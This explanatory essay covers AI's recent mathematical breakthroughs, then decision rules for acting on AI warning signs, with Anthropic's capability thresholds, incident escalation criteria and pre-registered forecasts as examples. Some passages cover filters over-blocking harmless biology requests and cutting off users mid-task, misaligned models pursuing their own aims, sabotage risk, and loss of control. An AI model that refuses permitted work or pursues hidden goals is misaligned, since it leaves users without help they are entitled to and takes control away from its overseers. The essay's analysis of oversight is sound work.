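Mathematicians had a short list of problems as famous as the Riemann hypothesis, including the other Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. If a company tries six such problems and has an independent 10% chance at each, the chance that it solves at least one is 1 − 0.9^6, or about 47%. Solving the Riemann hypothesis would then be less surprising than it looked, though most people would have picked that problem if they could name only one.

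### Whether AI solved only the problems that suited it

Through the summer of 2026 it was reasonable to suspect that AI was solving problems that happened to be easy for it. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), published in April, pointed out that success at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad might not carry over to research, because Olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers. In August, Quanta noted that AI's greatest successes in mathematics had been on problems posed by one man, Paul Erdős, and its *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes mathematicians trying to work out what made those problems unusual. AI had solved three of the 50 open problems on a fixed list kept by Epoch AI, mostly among the less interesting ones.

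A fair test needs a list of problems that the AI companies did not choose. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2 December 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The most resolved in any single year of that period was four.

The analysis also tested a more specific suspicion, that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. A single exception disproves a claim about all numbers or all shapes, and a computer can search through many candidates. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found nearly the same share in OpenAI's October release, where 78 of the 372 results (21%) were counterexamples.

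This is strong evidence against the idea that AI solved only obscure problems or only problems with a simple counterexample. It doesn't rule out every kind of selection, because 68 of the top 100 remain open. Perhaps the tools needed for the other 32 already existed in separate parts of the literature, and someone only had to combine them. The October paper on the Riemann hypothesis partly fits this, since it presents its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Problems that many papers discuss also come with many partial results, which give an AI system more to build on.

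The next year should help show whether the 32 problems AI has solved, a third of the list, were the ones that suited it. If they were, solutions will become rarer unless the models improve. If solutions keep coming at close to the same rate, it will be hard to argue that the first 32 were special.

### The odds on P versus NP

Some people made the opposite mistake and expected too much to follow from the Riemann proof. P versus NP, the most famous open problem in computer science, is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. A sudoku solution, for instance, is easy to check but may be hard to find. Mowshowitz reports that bettors on real-money prediction markets put the chance of someone resolving the problem before 2028 at 5% the week before and above 50% about a week later.

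Mowshowitz calls this an overreaction, though he thinks the original 5% was too low. Moving from 5% to 50% requires a likelihood ratio of 19, meaning that the Riemann proof was 19 times as likely in a world where someone resolves P versus NP by the end of 2027 as in a world where nobody does. But AI could easily have become good enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis without being close to resolving P versus NP. Suppose the chance of a Riemann proof by November 2026 was 40% in the first world and 10% in the second. The ratio is then 4, and the probability should rise from 5% to about 17%. An observer who started at a more sensible 10% should have reached about 31%.

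There are also reasons to treat the two problems differently. The October result had brought the Riemann hypothesis visibly closer to resolution, whereas complexity theorists have shown that several of their standard techniques cannot settle P versus NP. A trader who took the last solution as proof that the next famous problem would also be solved was committing something close to the first-step fallacy.

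The prices are also not very consistent with each other. Traders gave a 16% chance that someone would resolve the problem, and others would verify the solution, in the last 37 days of 2026. If every 37-day period had the same chance, the cumulative chance by the end of 2027 would be about 85%, far above the market price for that date. Mowshowitz thought the 16% was too high and the odds for 2029, 2030 and 2035 were too low.

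The traders may, however, have been acting on rumours of an unpublished result, in which case the Riemann proof explains only part of the rise. Patrick McKenzie, the writer who pointed out the jump, said he had not bet partly because he did not have better rumours than other buyers. If there were no such rumours, the autumn's forecasts look like the experiments with playing cards, in which people made too little of strong evidence and too much of weak evidence. The Metaculus date stayed nine years away even though the October paper was strong evidence about the Riemann hypothesis. Traders then raised the odds tenfold on P versus NP after the Riemann proof, which was much weaker evidence about that problem.

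## How to recognise a warning shot and decide when to act

A company or government that misjudges a sign of danger can ignore a real warning or pay for an unnecessary response. A lower threshold for action means fewer missed warnings but more false alarms, so whoever sets it needs to know how likely a danger must be before a response is worth paying for.

### Two errors and their costs

Let F be the cost of acting on a false alarm. Let M be the net loss from missing a real warning, which is the harm a response would have prevented minus the cost of that response. If p is the probability that the danger is real, acting has an expected loss of (1 − p) × F, and doing nothing has an expected loss of p × M. Acting is therefore better when

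*p > F ÷ (F + M)*

Suppose a developer's safety team looks at 1,000 comparable signs of trouble, 20 of which reveal a real danger. The team has a test that flags 80% of the dangerous signs and 10% of the harmless ones. The test raises 16 real alarms and 98 false ones, so 14% of alarms are real. If missing a danger does 19 times as much harm as acting on a false alarm, the team should act whenever the chance of danger is above 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. It should therefore act on every alarm, even though most are false. It can leave the other 886 signs alone, because only four of them, or about 0.5%, are dangerous.

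The answer changes if the response is more expensive or the danger is rarer. The table includes only the costs of mistakes, and one unit is the cost of a false alarm in the original example.

| Case, per 1,000 signs | Alarms that are real | Threshold | Cost of acting on every alarm | Cost of never acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 14% | 5% | 174 | 380 |
| Response costs four times as much | 14% | 20% | 456 | 320 |
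| Only 2 signs are dangerous, not 20 | 1.6% | 5% | 107 | 38 |

The evidence in the second case is the same as in the first, but acting is no longer worthwhile. Two people can therefore agree about how dangerous an AI system is and still disagree about what to do, because one is considering a two-week investigation and the other a national ban. In the original example, a real danger does 20 units of harm, so a 14% chance that the danger is real justifies preventive action that itself does up to 2.8 units of harm. A sensible plan would start with a small step, such as a closer look or a report to a regulator, and save more disruptive steps for stronger evidence.

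The rule is harder to use for AI than for smoke detectors because nobody has a list of 1,000 comparable signs from which to work out the base rate. It also gives little guidance when the possible loss is enormous. If M is a million times F, the threshold is about one in a million, so almost any odd test result would justify a response, and probability estimates that small are mostly guesswork. Drastic responses can also do great harm, for instance by letting a less careful competitor take the lead, so F may be much larger than it first appears.

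### False-alarm fatigue

The calculation treats each alarm separately, but people remember the last few. In the original example, the chance that the first five alarms are all false is about 47%. Someone who saw five false alarms in a row could easily conclude that the test was useless, even though it was working as designed.

Simmons and Sutter's study of tornado deaths suggests that this loss of trust can be harmful. The total harm from a false alarm is then F plus the harm from weaker responses to later alarms. With M at 19 and one alarm in seven real, acting on every alarm is worthwhile only if that total is less than about 3.1 units. F is 1 unit, so the policy stops being worthwhile if the harm from lost trust exceeds about 2.1 units.

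Anthropic had a problem of this kind after it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters that passed risky requests to an older, weaker model. The announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026), warned that the filters would sometimes catch harmless requests, and put the average at under 5% of sessions. But the filters caught almost all biology requests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the over-blocking "became a running joke" and that some users' sessions stopped mid-task. In August Anthropic rewrote the rules that separate allowed requests from risky ones, which cut diverted biology requests by about 85%.

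Blocking too much was defensible at first, because a false alarm only gave someone a worse answer, while Anthropic's tests had found that the model could give a would-be bioweapon maker "significant uplift". But the harm from false alarms adds up when they affect students, patients and biologists every day. The 85% figure doesn't show whether the new rules let through more harmless requests while still stopping the dangerous ones, or were just looser and let through more of both.

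Telling people the expected false-alarm rate beforehand is one way to protect their trust. Someone who knows that six in seven alarms will be false has less reason to start ignoring them after five false ones.

### Agreeing on the response in advance

Several causes of underreaction are easier to deal with before an alarm than after it. Writing down in advance which results would be worrying guards against the AI effect. A plan can also name who must act and authorise them to do so. The students in the smoke-filled room might have left sooner if someone had told them at the start to leave at the first sign of smoke.

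Anthropic built its Responsible Scaling Policy on this idea in 2023. If a model reached a certain level of ability, the company would introduce stricter safeguards. Anthropic (2026) explained in February that it had hoped the policy would force its own staff to finish safeguards on time and encourage competitors to adopt similar rules. It had also hoped that reaching a threshold would produce evidence that could persuade other companies and governments to act.

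The first two hopes partly came true. Anthropic developed better filters to meet its own requirements and activated them in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the original policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, puts the number of other companies with such frameworks at 11.

Attempts to persuade governments went badly. Anthropic found its thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway. That was reasonable under the decision rule, because a 30%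 chance of having crossed a threshold can justify a precaution with fairly small drawbacks, though the same chance is much less likely to convince a sceptical legislator.

### How capability thresholds work

A developer that uses capability thresholds describes a danger and works out what ability an AI system would need to cause it. The developer tests each new model for that ability and says what protections it will add if the model has it.

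Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) specifies that a model reaches CB-2 if a well-funded team could use it to do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, and produce a weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

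If a model crosses CB-2, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon, and give policymakers recommendations for detecting them. Anthropic's own experts draft the risk assessment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, then inform the board and the trust that helps govern the company.

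Anthropic made three such judgements in about ten weeks in the autumn of 2026. On 1 September, its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 placed the model above CB-1 and below CB-2, "with some uncertainty". Three weeks later, the company reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5. Its *System Card* (2026) for that model reported several of the same weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the higher threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and again judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. Most people can use this model only as Fable 5.2, which has stronger safeguards. Organisations doing beneficial research in biomedicine or cybersecurity can apply for the less restricted version, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

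The evidence on Mythos 5.2 was mixed. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise with two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare earths. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging which ideas were new and which details were important.

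Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is probably below CB-2, but he complains that nobody outside Anthropic knows what score would have put it above CB-2. He is also "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance", meaning the day when a model finally makes a sudden jump.

To see why he may be right, suppose a dangerous project has five steps that must all succeed, and a model has the same independent chance of completing each one.

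| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all five |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |

The model improves by the same amount each time, but most of the danger comes with the last improvement. A human expert who fixes the weakest step could cause a similar jump in danger without a new model. The teams in Anthropic's exercise also reported trouble with the software around the model, so better software alone might raise the scores. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility of sudden change as a limitation of its assessment of misalignment, the risk that models pursue harmful aims of their own.

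If each model is modestly better than the last, testers who compare only consecutive releases may find each result reassuring and miss a large total change. They can reduce this risk by comparing each model with the written definition and with a model from a year earlier.

How much the CB-2 decision matters depends on what Anthropic would do differently if it declared a crossing. It had already given Opus 5.5 the expanded biological safeguards it applied to Fable 5, so users might notice little change. Policymakers would gain more because they would receive Anthropic's analysis of the most dangerous routes to a weapon. Preparing that analysis takes little effort compared with holding back a model. "Some uncertainty" could mean 5% or 30%, but either figure may be high enough to justify a step this small.

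Anthropic has taken this approach with another threshold. When it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, it judged that the model could not automate enough AI research to require a report on the danger of sabotage. But Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that ruling out this capability relied on assessments "more subjective than we would like", and it published the report anyway.

### Revised thresholds and self-assessment

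Deciding in advance works only if the decision stays fixed, and Anthropic has changed its policy often. The original version required stricter safeguards once an AI system could survive and copy itself without help. In 2024 the company replaced that trigger with a checkpoint for autonomous abilities, which leads only to more testing and faster preparation. It no longer thought the original abilities were dangerous enough to require stricter safeguards. It also stopped relying on tests chosen in advance, arguing that they could miss new risks or be too cautious.

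Anthropic revised the CB-2 threshold in May 2026. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks it is reasonable to check whether a model can substitute for rare expertise, but worries that a model could help people develop new weapons in some other way.

In July, Anthropic revised its threshold for automating AI research. One way to cross it is for AI to double the rate of progress, so that one year brings as much as two years did before. If a normal year multiplied the effective computing power behind a model by 9, a doubled year would multiply it by 81. Anthropic also clarified that the threshold is not crossed if overall progress is steady, even if progress would be far slower without AI. It reasons that if AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, progress may continue at the same pace.

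The reasoning is sensible, but under the new wording a company could come to depend on AI for most of its research without crossing the threshold. The wording became important within months. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's research had sped up roughly twofold, and possibly threefold. Based on that estimate, Mowshowitz thinks the company should have treated the threshold as crossed.

He expects any leading laboratory to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that looks harmless, and to act if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. He still thinks companies should honour a threshold when crossing it seems not to matter, because people in a hurry to release a product will find reasons why the crossing doesn't count. He accepts that rules must sometimes be relaxed, since nobody will write a strict rule that can't be. A rule is most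 likely to be weakened when a model is waiting for release, so one reasonable compromise would be to apply any relaxation only to later models.

GovAI defends some of the retreat. In February Anthropic separated what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and said it could not follow the industry recommendations alone. GovAI prefers this honesty to commitments that the company would break. The change also shows that thresholds alone do not address competition. As a partial answer, Anthropic says it will delay a highly capable model if the company clearly has the lead, or if all its close competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. But it expects that it often won't know enough to tell whether either condition holds.

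A company that judges its own models also has a stake in the answer. Outside testers help, though how much depends on their access. Before Mythos 5.2 was released, METR (2026) tested the model's ability to do AI research, under an unpaid agreement, and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate that work. METR wrote the first draft of the published summary, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR disclosed these arrangements, so readers can take them into account. The test did not cover biology, and the judgement about CB-2 remained Anthropic's own.

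Companies also make ordinary mistakes. After the first year of its policy, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. A more serious lapse came to light in August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for those conversations for eleven months. Anthropic disclosed this itself, which counts in its favour, but a threshold offers no protection if the safeguard it is supposed to trigger is switched off.

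### Rules for escalating incidents

Thresholds apply to what a model can do in a test. Incidents need a different kind of rule, which sets out when to escalate a report and to whom. Existing reporting laws usually apply only after serious harm, so they did not cover the Hugging Face breach.

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (2026), Gomez, Harré and colleagues designed eight criteria and applied them to ten documented incidents. The first criteria are whether AI was a cause of the incident and whether the incident falls within the scope of the rules. An incident then goes straight to the highest category if a model helped with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, if someone stole a model, or if a developer lost control of one, whether or not anyone was hurt. Similarly, the World Health Organization requires countries to report any case of smallpox. The later criteria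 cover the severity of the harm, whether it crosses borders, whether it is permanent, and whether a near miss revealed a weakness that other systems share.

Another criterion applies to groups of incidents with the same cause, because many small incidents can add up to a large problem. Gomez and colleagues give the example of sexualised fake images, which the chatbot Grok produced at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour without the consent of the people shown. No single image would count as a major incident. They also want regulators to watch for abnormal changes in harms that never stop completely, as banks do with fraud.

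Five of the ten incidents reached the highest category, which calls for international coordination. Two led to a lower-level alert, and the criteria ruled out three, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. The exercise shows that the criteria can be applied to real cases, but not how accurate they are. The same researchers chose the incidents and wrote the criteria, and ten cases with no agreed right answers are too few to estimate how often the criteria would miss a danger or raise a false alarm.

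Counting incidents is a poor substitute for such rules. Suppose crashes involving self-driving cars rise from 20 to 40 a year while the distance they drive rises from one million miles to four million. The risk per mile has halved even though crashes have doubled. Reports can also increase because journalists take more interest. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), Abraham, Chen and colleagues tried to correct for these effects with statistical models, but found them not reliable enough by themselves. They propose that panels of experts use the data to declare which of six phases a type of harm has reached, from no known cases, through rapid growth, to rare and under control.

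An official declaration could work like Yudkowsky's fire alarm, though it would probably come late. In the self-driving data that Abraham and colleagues studied, incidents took an average of 170 days to be reported. Experts may also hesitate to declare an emergency for the same reasons as anyone else.

Escalation rules address only some causes of underreaction. They work well against confusion about who should respond and the temptation to dismiss a near miss, but they depend on somebody noticing and reporting an incident. A proof of a famous theorem by an AI, or a steady rise in test scores, would never trigger them, because neither is an incident. The rules also don't give the person who receives a report any power to make competing companies slow down.

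### Recording forecasts before a test

Thresholds and escalation rules govern actions. People can also make their beliefs easier to check by writing down, before a major evaluation, what they expect and what they would conclude from each possible result. The 2024 version of Anthropic's policy partly did this by calling for "informal estimates" of how future improvements would affect a model's performance on the same tasks. A fuller record would include the views of outside experts and sceptics.

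Suppose an evaluator writes down three estimates before testing a new model: a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, a 50% chance of a high score if it is, and a 5% chance of a high score if it is not. By Bayes' rule, a high score should raise the 10% to about 53%, and a low score should reduce it to about 5.5%. If the evaluator sees a high score and moves only to 20%, the written estimates make the underreaction obvious, as they would an overreaction.

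The exercise can also show that a test is not worth waiting for. If the threshold for adding a safeguard is a 20% probability, the decision depends on the test result. If the threshold is 5%, the developer should add the safeguard without waiting, because even a low score leaves the probability at 5.5%. Writing the numbers down before the test would also answer Mowshowitz's complaint about Mythos 5.2, since everyone would know which score would have changed the decision.

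Forecasters may give vague answers to protect themselves, and a company may not want to publish details of a dangerous test. Forecasts cover only the tests that someone thought to run. Most importantly, forecasts correct slow updating and shifting standards but don't change anyone's incentives. A developer could record honest forecasts, conclude from the results that its model was dangerous, and release it anyway because a competitor was about to release a similar one.
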